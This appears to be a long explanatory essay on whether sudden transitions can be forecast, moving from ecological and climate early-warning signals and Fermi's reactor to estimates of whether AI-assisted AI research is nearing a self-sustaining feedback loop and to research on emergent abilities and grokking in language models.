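A field experiment came somewhat closer to real forecasting. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), ecologists added top predators to a lake over three years to overturn its food web. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the change was complete, but when they did, the food web was already reorganising. The ecologists also knew that a shift was likely because they were causing it, and they monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison.

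Such thresholds have been harder to find outside experiments. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), a review, cites an extensive analysis of field data in which researchers could rarely detect a threshold response to a small change in conditions. It adds that most studies of ecological tipping points rely on models, partly because sufficiently long, high-quality records are rare. Variety and adaptation within an ecosystem may also make a change gradual that would otherwise be sudden. The same could easily be true of an industry in which many companies react to bottlenecks as they appear.

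### A disputed forecast

The most ambitious use of these signals so far concerns the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) checked whether variance and autocorrelation were rising, and also used the changes to estimate that the collapse would come around the middle of this century. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), relying on climate models, had judged a full collapse unlikely before 2100.

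In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) made the circulation collapse in a detailed climate model, then applied the usual statistics to the years before the collapse. The results depended on which stretch of years they analysed. This is a serious problem for predicting a date, because a forecaster doesn't know in advance which stretch to use. Longer records would help, but they would have to be very long. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found up to 250 years of warning in another model, after about 550 years of monitoring.

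The forecast also assumes that the system will go through a fold. *Predicting tipping points* (2026), which asks whether large irreversible changes in the climate can be anticipated, notes that the studies take this for granted. If the system has no fold, the extrapolated date is meaningless. The signals can't show whether it has one, because slower recovery can have other causes.

The critics disagree about whether the circulation is safe. Van Westen and colleagues conclude that it is on course to tip, using a physical signal based on how much fresh water it carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*, by contrast, cites newly identified mechanisms that should stabilise the circulation. It also notes that none of the models in the IPCC's latest assessment showed an abrupt collapse this century, although the panel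 lowered its confidence in that finding from the "high" of earlier assessments.

Warning signs based on a specific mechanism look more promising than general statistical ones. *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026) describes a detailed ocean simulation in which the Gulf Stream shifted 219 kilometres north within two years, a few decades before the circulation collapsed. An observer could look for such a shift directly. But the evidence linking the shift to a later collapse comes entirely from the simulation, so the warning's reliability depends on the model's accuracy.

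### Jumps that come unannounced

The systems discussed so far drift slowly towards a fold. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes this from two other kinds of tipping, which can happen without a fold or any loss of stability.

One is tipping by noise. Suppose that F in the worked example stays at 0.21. The stable state is at 0.3 and the unstable one at 0.7, so a single shock of more than 0.4 pushes the system past the unstable state. Nothing drifts beforehand, and the recovery time stays at 2.5 until the shock. Ashwin and colleagues call this kind of tipping "intrinsically unpredictable". An observer who knew both states and the usual size of shocks could still estimate how likely a jump was in a given year, but the signals of critical slowing down would not improve that estimate.

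The other is tipping by speed. A ball in a bowl stays near the bottom if someone carries the bowl slowly across a room. If the person jerks the bowl, the ball can fly out, even though the bowl's shape hasn't changed. The worked example can tip in the same way if F stays at 0 and both states move downwards at a steady speed, always one unit apart. The system follows its moving resting state with a lag. It keeps up at speeds of up to 0.25 per time unit, but above that the lag grows until the unstable state overtakes the system.

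The margin between safe and unsafe speeds can be narrow. Ashwin and colleagues took a very simple model of the Earth's temperature and changed its parameters between the same two settings at different rates. The temperature strayed and then came back at a rate of 0.18 a year, but ran away at 0.19. Since the settings were the same in both cases, knowing which ones are safe would not have been enough to predict the outcome.

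Some tipping caused by the speed of change may be predictable. If the speed is steady, the problem becomes an ordinary fold when measured relative to the moving resting state, and Ashwin and colleagues expect that methods similar to the usual ones might then work. This simplification is generally not possible when the speed varies.

These cases explain why an absence of warning signals is weak evidence of safety. Scheffer and colleagues add that the method can also miss a jump if outside conditions change abruptly and permanently, if the record is too short, or if the pattern of shocks changes and masks the signal. False alarms also happen, by chance or because of an unrelated trend. Even a true signal may not lead to a catastrophe. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) points out that recovery also slows before a milder kind of transition, in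 which a state loses its stability without suddenly disappearing.

### How Fermi predicted the critical layer

In late 1942, Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago built the first nuclear reactor by stacking layers of graphite blocks, many containing uranium. The team knew well before the end roughly which layer would make the chain reaction self-sustaining, so crossing that threshold did not surprise anyone.

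When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. The prediction relies on k, the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. Every chain dies out if k is below 1, but if k is above 1, the number of neutrons grows until something stops it. A larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, so each new layer raised k.

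The pile was already active below the threshold, because uranium nuclei occasionally split by themselves and every neutron they released started a short chain. The average chain contains 1 + k + k² + … neutrons, or 1/(1 − k). That is 10 neutrons when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. The neutron intensity therefore rises steeply as the pile approaches the threshold, and its reciprocal falls to zero there.

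Fermi's team measured the intensity as the pile grew and plotted essentially this reciprocal, corrected for the changing size of the pile. They extended the line to zero to predict the critical size. To use invented figures, if the reciprocal is 0.10 after layer 50 and 0.04 after layer 54, it is falling by 0.015 per layer and will reach zero during layer 57. The actual pile had 57 layers when it went critical on 2 December 1942, close to the team's prediction.

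That day the team pulled out the last control rod in steps. After each step the intensity rose and then levelled off, as Fermi had calculated, until the final step, when it kept rising.

Critical slowing down occurred here too. A burst of extra neutrons takes about 7 generations to fall by half when k is 0.9, and about 69 when k is 0.99. But Fermi didn't need to study fluctuations, because he knew the law, could safely measure multiplication while k was below 1, and knew what the next layer would contain.

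### Which of these conditions AI development meets

Critical slowing down requires a resting state to recover to. AI capability has none because it keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate might have one. Jones's model offers a way to check what would happen to that rate near a threshold.

In that model the growth rate g equals δ × L^λ × A^(−β). Suppose that research labour L comes partly from outside inputs M, such as people and computing power, which grow at a rate m. AI supplies the rest of the growth in labour through an elasticity s, so that L = M × A^s. If people do all the research, s is 0. If AI does all of it, s is 1. For a given s, the growth rate then changes according to

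dg/dt = g × (λm − (β − λs) × g)

As long as λs is below β, growth settles at a resting rate of λm/(β − λs). This rate climbs as AI takes over more of the research and s rises. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, as in the earlier example, the resting rate is 3.3 times its starting value (at s = 0) when s reaches 0.5, about 6 times at 0.6, and 50 times at 0.7. Once s reaches the threshold of about 0.71, there is no resting rate and growth accelerates by itself.

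A small disturbance around the resting rate fades at the rate λm, which doesn't depend on s, so this threshold would produce no critical slowing down. Variance and autocorrelation could look normal right up to the threshold, and the warning would be that progress was speeding up.

In this respect the model is more like Fermi's pile than like the fold. The resting growth rate is a fixed source divided by the distance to the threshold, as the neutron intensity was, with λs/β in place of k. The reciprocal of the growth rate therefore falls in a straight line as s rises. If the model were right, one could plot that reciprocal against s and extend the line to zero to find the threshold, much as Fermi did.

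The growth rate may not give timely warning, because it takes time to settle. If outside inputs grow by about 65 percent a year (m = 0.5), a disturbance takes nearly three years to fade, so observed growth would be well below the value it would settle at while s was rising. And s might rise quickly. The share of Anthropic's research work that AI completes under only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent in five months, though this share is not the same thing as s. The usual warning signals also depend on slow change. Ashwin and colleagues note that analyses of recorded data require conditions to change much more slowly than the system recovers, and that there is no general reason for this to be true.

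The records are also too short and too uneven for the statistics. METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index cover only a few years, new models arrive at irregular intervals, and test makers replace tests that have become too easy for the models. Even with 20 evenly spaced measurements from each of two periods, a rise in autocorrelation from 0.37 to 0.82 could be due to chance. This is the rise in the worked example when recovery becomes five times slower. The difference of 0.45 would have a standard error of about 0.24, so it would be less than the usual threshold of two standard errors.

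A threshold is even harder to foresee when there is only one case to study. Scheffer and colleagues observe that people can find a threshold by experience where they see the same transition many times, as in lakes, but that the climate offers little opportunity to do this. AI development as a whole offers no such opportunity. Models also sometimes change suddenly during a single training run, but this is much more like the yeast experiment, because a developer can take thousands of measurements and repeat the run.

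Physicists in 1942 had good reason to trust their law, the equation for neutron multiplication, and each new layer gave them another chance to check it. The equation for AI research is a guess borrowed from economics. Its constants are uncertain and may change as research moves from easy problems to hard ones, or when computing power becomes the bottleneck. Progress also speeds up when a company doubles its spending, even though this doesn't bring k closer to 1, so a rising growth rate alone is not enough to tell how near the threshold is.

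Even so, multiplication below the threshold is the most useful thing to look for in AI research. It doesn't require a fold, and it already exists if AI systems contribute anything to making better ones. To use it, forecasters would need to separate AI's contribution to progress from that of people and additional computing power. Fermi could do the equivalent by counting neutrons and layers, but nobody yet has a comparable measurement for AI research. A company also doesn't know how much of the research its next model will take over until it has built the model.

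## Measuring how close AI research is to a self-sustaining loop

The closest anyone has come to measuring how near AI research is to a self-sustaining loop is a rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. They multiply three numbers that describe one trip round the feedback loop. If the product is above 1, the acceleration is self-sustaining. They estimate the product at a little over 0.5 and probably rising, but the number that matters most comes from a staff survey that they themselves don't trust.

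### Three factors

Suppose algorithms become 1 percent more efficient, so a developer needs about 1 percent less computing power to train a model of a given capability. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems add to research effort, which combines human researchers, AI researchers and the computing power for experiments. The added effort improves the algorithms further. The loop sustains itself if the initial 1 percent improvement leads to a further improvement of more than 1 percent.

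Cunningham and colleagues call the last step the return to research. In Jones's model it is λ/β, the ratio of the crowding exponent to the exponent for how quickly ideas get harder to find. When algorithms improve at a steady rate, this ratio equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They take their efficiency figure from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, in which efficiency roughly tripled every year. Staff numbers at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold, so research effort also roughly tripled each year, which puts the return to research at about 1.

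The team uses the Epoch Capabilities Index to convert algorithmic progress into capability gains. Across the models in Epoch's data, doubling training compute is associated with a gain of about 4.5 points, and the team assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency would have the same effect. The calculation uses natural logarithms, so the conversion factor becomes 6.5 points per log unit.

The remaining factor is how much research effort responds to AI capability. With the other two at 1 and 6.5, it must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, for the loop to sustain itself. Each extra index point must therefore raise research effort by about 15 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so switching models would have had to make the company's research about 15 percent more productive.

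The team uses Anthropic's recent history to estimate how much each point has actually raised productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with the company's first coding agent. Studies at that time found no clear productivity gain from AI, but Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain. That is 9 percent per point, compounded over 16 points, so the product is about 0.56. The engineers would have had to become about 12 times as productive to reach the threshold.

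The loop can still speed up progress when the product is below 1. In Jones's model, a product that stayed at 0.56 would eventually make progress about 2.3 times as fast as outside inputs alone could.

### How errors would move the verdict

Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration very rough, and changing a single input can move the product a long way:

| Change to the calculation | Product |
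|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 1.2 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year | 0.21 |
| Engineers are twice as productive, not four times | 0.28 |
| Labour makes up only a third of research effort | 0.19 |
| Nearly all the productivity gain came with the last 8 points | 1.05 |

The growth rates in the second and third rows are published estimates. The threefold figure covers only pretraining, whereas Ho's later figure of tenfold a year covers every stage of development. The 1.5-fold figure comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues and applies to pretraining at small scale. Since 2024, few developers have revealed how much computing power they used to train their models, so recent efficiency gains are hard to separate from extra spending.

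Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run its own coding models had risen 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would lower the return to research and raise the threshold. The team leaves out this increase because it doesn't know how much of total spending is involved and the efficiency estimate predates the change.

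The survey figure is the weakest input. The team thinks the fourfold gain is "very likely to be an overestimate", and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4- to twofold. The figure also comes from the system card (the published safety and capability report) for a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the 16 index points and the fourfold gain don't quite match.

Even an accurate figure for engineers would overstate the gain in research effort, because research also needs experiments. The team cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour has the same weight in research effort, quadrupling it raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or 3 percent per index point.

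The value of a point may also have risen recently, which the average would not show. Suppose the first 8 of the 16 points raised productivity by only 10 percent, and the last 8 raised it to four times its starting level. Each recent point would be worth about 16 percent, just above the threshold, although the average would still be 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point is increasing. They observe that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

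Their paper also contains the parts of a second estimate that needs no survey. In a company that spends its money efficiently, an input's share of research spending equals its elasticity. If a tenth of the research budget goes on running AI researchers, then 1 percent more of them adds about 0.1 percent to research effort. Older studies of the trade-off between training a better model and running a weaker one for longer suggest that one index point is worth 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. Companies don't publish the spending share, so the team can't complete the calculation. On these numbers, though, research effort would rise by 15 percent per point only if running AI researchers took up at least half of research spending. This makes me doubt that any company has crossed the threshold, though the studies are old and treat a better model as equivalent to more copies of a worse one.

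The factor of 6.5 depends on the assumption that better algorithms improve capability as much as more computing power does. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by retraining old model designs with and without particular innovations. Tadepalli reports that they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, while those whose benefit doesn't depend on scale contributed a factor of only about 2.6. If future discoveries follow the same pattern, a developer with a fixed amount of computing power would gain much less from them than the calculation assumes. Cunningham and colleagues' partial reply is that developers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they were scaling up, and that researchers with fixed computing power would look for different ones.

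The calculation also leaves out two loops that could add to the total. More capable models bring in revenue, which buys more chips and data. They can also reduce the compute AI systems need, so a company can run more AI researchers on the same chips. Either loop could push the total above 1 even if the main loop alone is below 1.

### Where the loop could stall

The three factors could also change while the loop speeds up. The need for human judgement is one possible limit. If AI agents can carry out experiments but can't tell which ones are worth doing, adding more agents will soon help little. Anthropic's comparisons suggest that this limit is loosening. Its models made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the models it released in 2025. That is the company's own assessment, and choosing between given options is easier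 than setting a research direction.

Another possibility is a growth spurt, in which AI quickly improves the parts of the work that suit it, and progress then slows until the other parts improve. Suppose that training a model involves two processes of equal cost. If AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls only by about half, and further gains on that process barely reduce it. Some processes also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can at most become twice as fast.

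METR observed something like this in July 2026 with NanoGPT, a small language model that contributors try to train as quickly as possible. METR estimated from interviews that each 1 percent increase in training speed costs about $2,500 in human work. Agents found their first improvements for less than that, but mostly stopped finding more after a few thousand dollars of spending. This fits the idea that agents find the easy improvements and then run out. However, the agents' results come from a single run, and a more capable model might achieve a greater speedup.

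A loop might also keep accelerating but stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that improve algorithms from the broader abilities needed across the economy. An agent can check a faster algorithm by running and timing it, and it can often check a mathematical proof mechanically too. Much other work has no such test. AI systems might therefore improve at an accelerating rate at code, mathematics and their own training while their progress elsewhere remains ordinary. The team considers this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. It would also be harder to detect, since economic statistics could look normal while algorithmic efficiency rose quickly.

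### Software returns and the supply of experiments

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, ask what would happen if AI could do all AI research and the supply of chips stayed fixed. In that case, progress accelerates if the return to research is above 1.

Eth and Davidson put the return at between 1 and 4. Other estimates are generally lower. Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) found 0.83 for computer chess, with a range of 0.53 to 1.12. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use an estimate of 1.2 from computer vision, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Ho and Whitfill (2025) found 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Only the range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw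 heavily on the same earlier estimates, so the figures aren't fully independent.

Such figures are also hard to apply to an explosion driven by software alone, because they cover years when AI laboratories both hired more staff and bought more computing power. In such an explosion, only the labour would grow. Whether the old returns would still apply depends on how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

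Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, research effort can grow without limit as AI labour grows, but if it is below 1, research effort has a ceiling. For example, if the two inputs start out equally important and the elasticity is 0.5, even unlimited labour can only double research effort. With an elasticity below 1, an explosion would require progress to feed on itself without more AI labour, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

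Whitfill and Wu used prices to estimate how easily AI companies can substitute computing power for researchers. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have shifted heavily towards computing power. Whitfill and Wu compared the ratio of research computing power to staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek with the ratio of the two prices. This gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which suggests that the two are good substitutes.

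They then assumed instead that researchers need a certain number of experiments close to the size of the newest models, so experiments get bigger as the models do. Under this assumption, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, and the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

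The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, and they consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing power over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power. A later estimate for OpenAI in 2024 suggests that experiments took about 90 percent of its research and development computing power and final training runs only 10 percent. Assuming the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, because only changes in the ratio affect the elasticity. If the true ratio did change, both elasticity estimates could be wrong, the second one badly.

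Eth and Davidson had already considered slow training runs and costly experiments as possible obstacles. They argued that better algorithms have historically made both more efficient, so the same chips could run ever more experiments. The disagreement is largely about how small a useful experiment can be. Eth and Davidson's argument works if experiments can stay the same size, but in Whitfill and Wu's second version, better algorithms improve the experiments and the newest models in equal proportion, so the number of near-full-size experiments doesn't change. AI systems doing research could still get around this problem if they became better than people at predicting large-scale results from small tests.

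Tadepalli has newer estimates for the two returns that must both exceed 1 in his model. They are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, meaning the share of research tasks that AI can do. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges only reflect how much published estimates disagree. His model also leaves out the computing power for experiments, so it can't settle the dispute over them.

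His result is compatible with the product of 0.56 because the two address different questions. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI helps research enough today, while Tadepalli asks whether the loop would eventually accelerate if recent rates of improvement held as AI took over more of the work. AI could easily provide too little help today even if the loop might accelerate later.

### What the laboratories report

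Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that only evidence from inside AI companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI speeds up AI development. That seems right, but the companies mostly publish numbers about activity rather than speedup.

Counting lines of code can overstate how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But if writing code takes up half of an engineer's time and AI makes that half eight times as fast, the whole job becomes only about 1.8 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. At Anthropic, human review of the code has apparently become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The share of code that Claude writes is also unclear, since The Decoder's headline is *Anthropic says Claude now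 writes over 90% of its code*.

Anthropic's more ambitious indicator is the share of its research and development that its models complete with only high-level supervision, which the company puts at 26 percent. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes and rated how far AI has automated it. This comes closer to measuring automation than counting lines of code does. But Anthropic publishes only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings or see which tasks remain. Staff time is also an imperfect weight, because a rare decision about which model to build may matter more than weeks of routine work, and because people stop spending time on tasks they have handed over to AI.

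In Tadepalli's model, if AI did 26 percent of research tasks at unlimited speed and people did the rest unaided, research output would rise only about 2.2-fold. The actual gain could be larger, because AI also helps with tasks it can't do alone. Still, the example shows that a company can be far from runaway progress even when AI does a quarter of its research.

OpenAI instead describes its systems' research tasks by how long they would take its staff, but whether a model succeeds also depends on the kind of task. Cunningham and colleagues find in recent company documents that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but still fail most complex debugging problems.

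The 100-fold rise in OpenAI's use of its own coding models shows where the company thinks computing power is most useful. But the rise may have started from almost nothing, and the money a company spends on AI researchers doesn't measure what they discover.

### Has progress already bent upwards?

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that the record shows "no inflection point", and therefore no sign of an intelligence explosion. His main chart shows AI progress as a straight line up to the third quarter of 2025. He calculated that line from the growth of training computing power, using a scaling law (a formula that relates computing power to predicted performance), rather than plotting measured results. A line drawn this way would stay straight even if AI systems had begun to speed up their own development.

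By METR's measure, AI progress has sped up. The time horizon doubled every 196 days on average between 2019 and 2025, but every 131 days from 2023 on, and the two margins of error don't overlap.

The feedback loop probably didn't cause the faster trend, at least at first. That trend began in 2023, when AI did so little research that Whitfill and Wu treat its contribution as zero. Tadepalli uses an estimate that algorithms account for 46 percent of the growth in time horizons and computing power for the rest. Rising investment could explain much of the speedup.

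El Louadi has a better argument, based on cost. He reasons that if AI were improving itself, each further gain should need less human effort and money, but annual research spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025. Over the same period, yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, shrank from 16.1 points to 3.6. The exam is a poor measure of progress because gains have to shrink as scores approach 100 percent. But the rise in spending suggests that progress still depended on outside inputs in 2025, which is consistent with a product below 1. It is weak evidence about 2026, when AI systems took over a much larger share of the work.

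### Measures that can run to infinity

Better data would not help much if they measured the wrong thing. Ord gives the example of the average time between failures, a standard measure in engineering. A system that gets 99 percent of steps right makes a mistake about once in 100 steps. At 99.9 percent it makes one in about 1,000, and at 100 percent it never makes one, so the average time between failures becomes infinite. This would look like a singularity on a chart, even though the system had only become perfectly reliable at one kind of task.

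Ord points out that an infinite time horizon on METR's measure would mean perfect reliability, at any length, on the kinds of computer task in METR's collection. Such a system might still learn slowly from experience or lack creativity, because the tasks don't test for these. In practice, METR can't measure very long horizons, because its longest tasks take people about 16 hours.

This matters for Tadepalli's comfortable figure of 3.45 for capability, which he derives from the time horizon. He assumes that a model can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. He then uses the lengths of 96 METR tasks to calculate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the research that still needs people. Under his formula, AI would do all AI research if the horizon became infinite. But if some short tasks need judgement that METR doesn't test, people would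 still have to do them however long the horizon became. The share of research that AI can do may therefore be growing more slowly than he estimates.

Computational efficiency could be a misleading measure in the same way. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make today's methods succeed in fields where no program can score the answers. Even after a singularity in efficiency, people might still be better at some kinds of work.

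Whether progress counts as accelerating can also depend on the scale. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the usual rating system. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same problem, and Cunningham and colleagues choose a scale by defining capability as the exponential of the index. Their conclusion about the loop doesn't depend on this choice. A scale that increases the measured response of capability to algorithms reduces the measured response of research effort to capability by the same factor, so the product of the two responses stays the same.

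### The data that would help most

Cunningham and colleagues name three main gaps in knowledge: how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the laboratories, how the laboratories divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI researchers, and how much AI contributes to discoveries. They suggest that companies publish the computing power behind models released since 2024, their spending on each input over time, and the share of technical advances that AI produces.

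Tadepalli would first measure how fast efficiency is growing. In his simulations, knowing that rate alone would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether the loop can sustain itself, compared with 24 percent for all his other inputs together. An explosion occurred in 85 percent of the runs in the fastest fifth for efficiency growth and in none of those in the slowest fifth. Existing estimates of the rate differ by a factor of more than ten. This ranking holds only within his model, and the need for experiments could matter just as much as efficiency growth.

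A company could study that need directly by giving its teams random amounts of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues admit that this would be expensive, and propose reducing the cost by varying AI labour instead of human labour. A randomised trial that gave some researchers a more capable model could replace the survey behind the 9 percent figure.

The easiest proposal to carry out is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with twice as much of both. If doubling only the researchers would produce nearly as much progress as doubling both, a shortage of experiments is unlikely to stop the loop soon. If it would add almost no progress, adding automated researchers won't help much either until they can learn more from each experiment.

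## Sudden new abilities in AI models and how far they were predicted

A forecaster could know exactly how fast AI is improving overall and still not know which abilities it will gain. A language model's average error falls smoothly as developers scale it up, but particular abilities sometimes seem to appear suddenly. If the ability to run long research projects appeared suddenly, AI's contribution to research could change a great deal from one model to the next.

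### Smooth averages and the 2022 claim

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Developers average this loss over a huge amount of text, and the average falls along a regular curve as they use more computing power. Wei, Tay and colleagues note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that these curves hold over more than seven orders of magnitude.

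Average loss can hide large improvements on rare tokens. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and that a larger model gives the right answer a probability of 90 percent instead of 10. With natural logarithms, the loss on those tokens falls by about 2.2 nats (the unit of loss), but the average falls by only about 0.00002, so the loss curve looks the same even though the model has learned to add.

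Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In their examples, performance stays near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rises well above it. Versions of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, got almost no three-digit sums right. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion parameters to start getting them right. On the MMLU exam, smaller models did no better than guessing, but models trained with 30 to 50 times as much computing power beat that level.

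"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" gives an example in which a model's own developers misjudged what a new ability would require. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the design was wrong for the task, but Google later beat chance with a 540-billion-parameter model of the same general design.

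### The scoring reply

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has L steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and the test gives credit only if every step is right. If errors are independent, the model's success rate is p^L.

| Accuracy per step | Success on 5 steps | Success on 50 steps |
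|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59.0% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77.4% | 7.7% |
| 98% | 90.4% | 36.4% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 60.5% |

If a task has 50 steps and a model must get every one right, raising its accuracy per step from 90 to 99 percent raises its success rate on the task from 0.5 percent to about 60 percent. The model has only become more reliable at steps it could already do, but the jump looks like a new ability on a graph.

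Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the sudden improvement in GPT-3's arithmetic depended on how it was measured. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the improvement became gradual. When they asked many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance, so the earlier scores of zero were partly a result of short tests. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, they found that more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing metrics. They could even produce "emergent" abilities in ordinary image networks by choosing a harsh enough metric.

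Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual gains. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss improved in small models while the scores stayed flat, but this didn't let them predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

The scoring explanation is convincing for arithmetic, but it helps forecasters less than it seems to. The all-or-nothing score is what matters for many purposes, since a single false step invalidates a proof. Small errors in the predicted accuracy per step also cause large errors in the forecast. If someone predicts 98 percent accuracy per step and the true figure is 99, they will expect a success rate of 36 percent on the 50-step task instead of 60.

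### Jumps that better scoring doesn't remove

Some jumps in ability still appear under a different metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored MMLU and a similar Chinese exam using a continuous measure, the probability that models gave to the correct answer. Scores still started to improve only once the training loss had fallen below a certain level.

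Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because a model's choice depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). Suppose a small model gives the right answer a 5 percent probability and the best wrong answer 1 percent, while a larger model gives them 10 and 12 percent. The right answer has become twice as likely, but the larger model gets the question wrong. On one science exam, the log probability of the right answer correlated strongly with computing power (above 0.75) for about 90 percent of questions. When the team counted only probability relative to the listed options, that share fell to 40 percent.

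Chance also affects the size at which an ability seems to emerge. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that models differing only in their random starting weights can split into two groups, one that acquires an ability and one that doesn't. The probability of acquiring it changes gradually as models get larger. But developers usually train only one large model of each size, so they see a failure at one size and a success at the next. If the probabilities at three sizes are 10, 50 and 90 percent, the ability could first appear at any of them.

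Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found the same randomness in timing. They studied ten training runs at each of five model sizes, on a task that requires continuing a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all of the models with 160 or 410 million parameters did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied between runs. The ability appeared abruptly, together with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model uses. When the team copied the new attention patterns into a snapshot of the model from just before the jump, the snapshot gained most of the ability.

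The jump was real and had an identifiable cause inside the model. A forecaster could predict its likelihood at a given model size better than its timing in a particular training run.

### Grokking and measures from inside the network

The best-understood sudden change during training is grokking, a late shift from memorising to generalising. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) credits Power and colleagues with discovering it in 2022. A typical experiment uses addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. Researchers train a small network on some of the possible sums and test it on the rest. The network soon memorises the training sums but fails on the others. Its behaviour then hardly changes for a long time, until its error on the unseen sums drops sharply.

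Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. It represents numbers as angles and adds them by rotating around a circle. Once they knew the mechanism, they could measure how much of it was present earlier in training, and they found that it had grown throughout the plateau. The visible jump came at the end, when the network completed the mechanism and then removed the memorised answers.

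Measures of this kind are called progress measures, and they show that a sudden change in behaviour can have a gradual cause. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that researchers typically derive them from the finished network and then apply them to earlier snapshots. This makes them less useful for forecasting, because a forecaster doesn't have the finished network yet.

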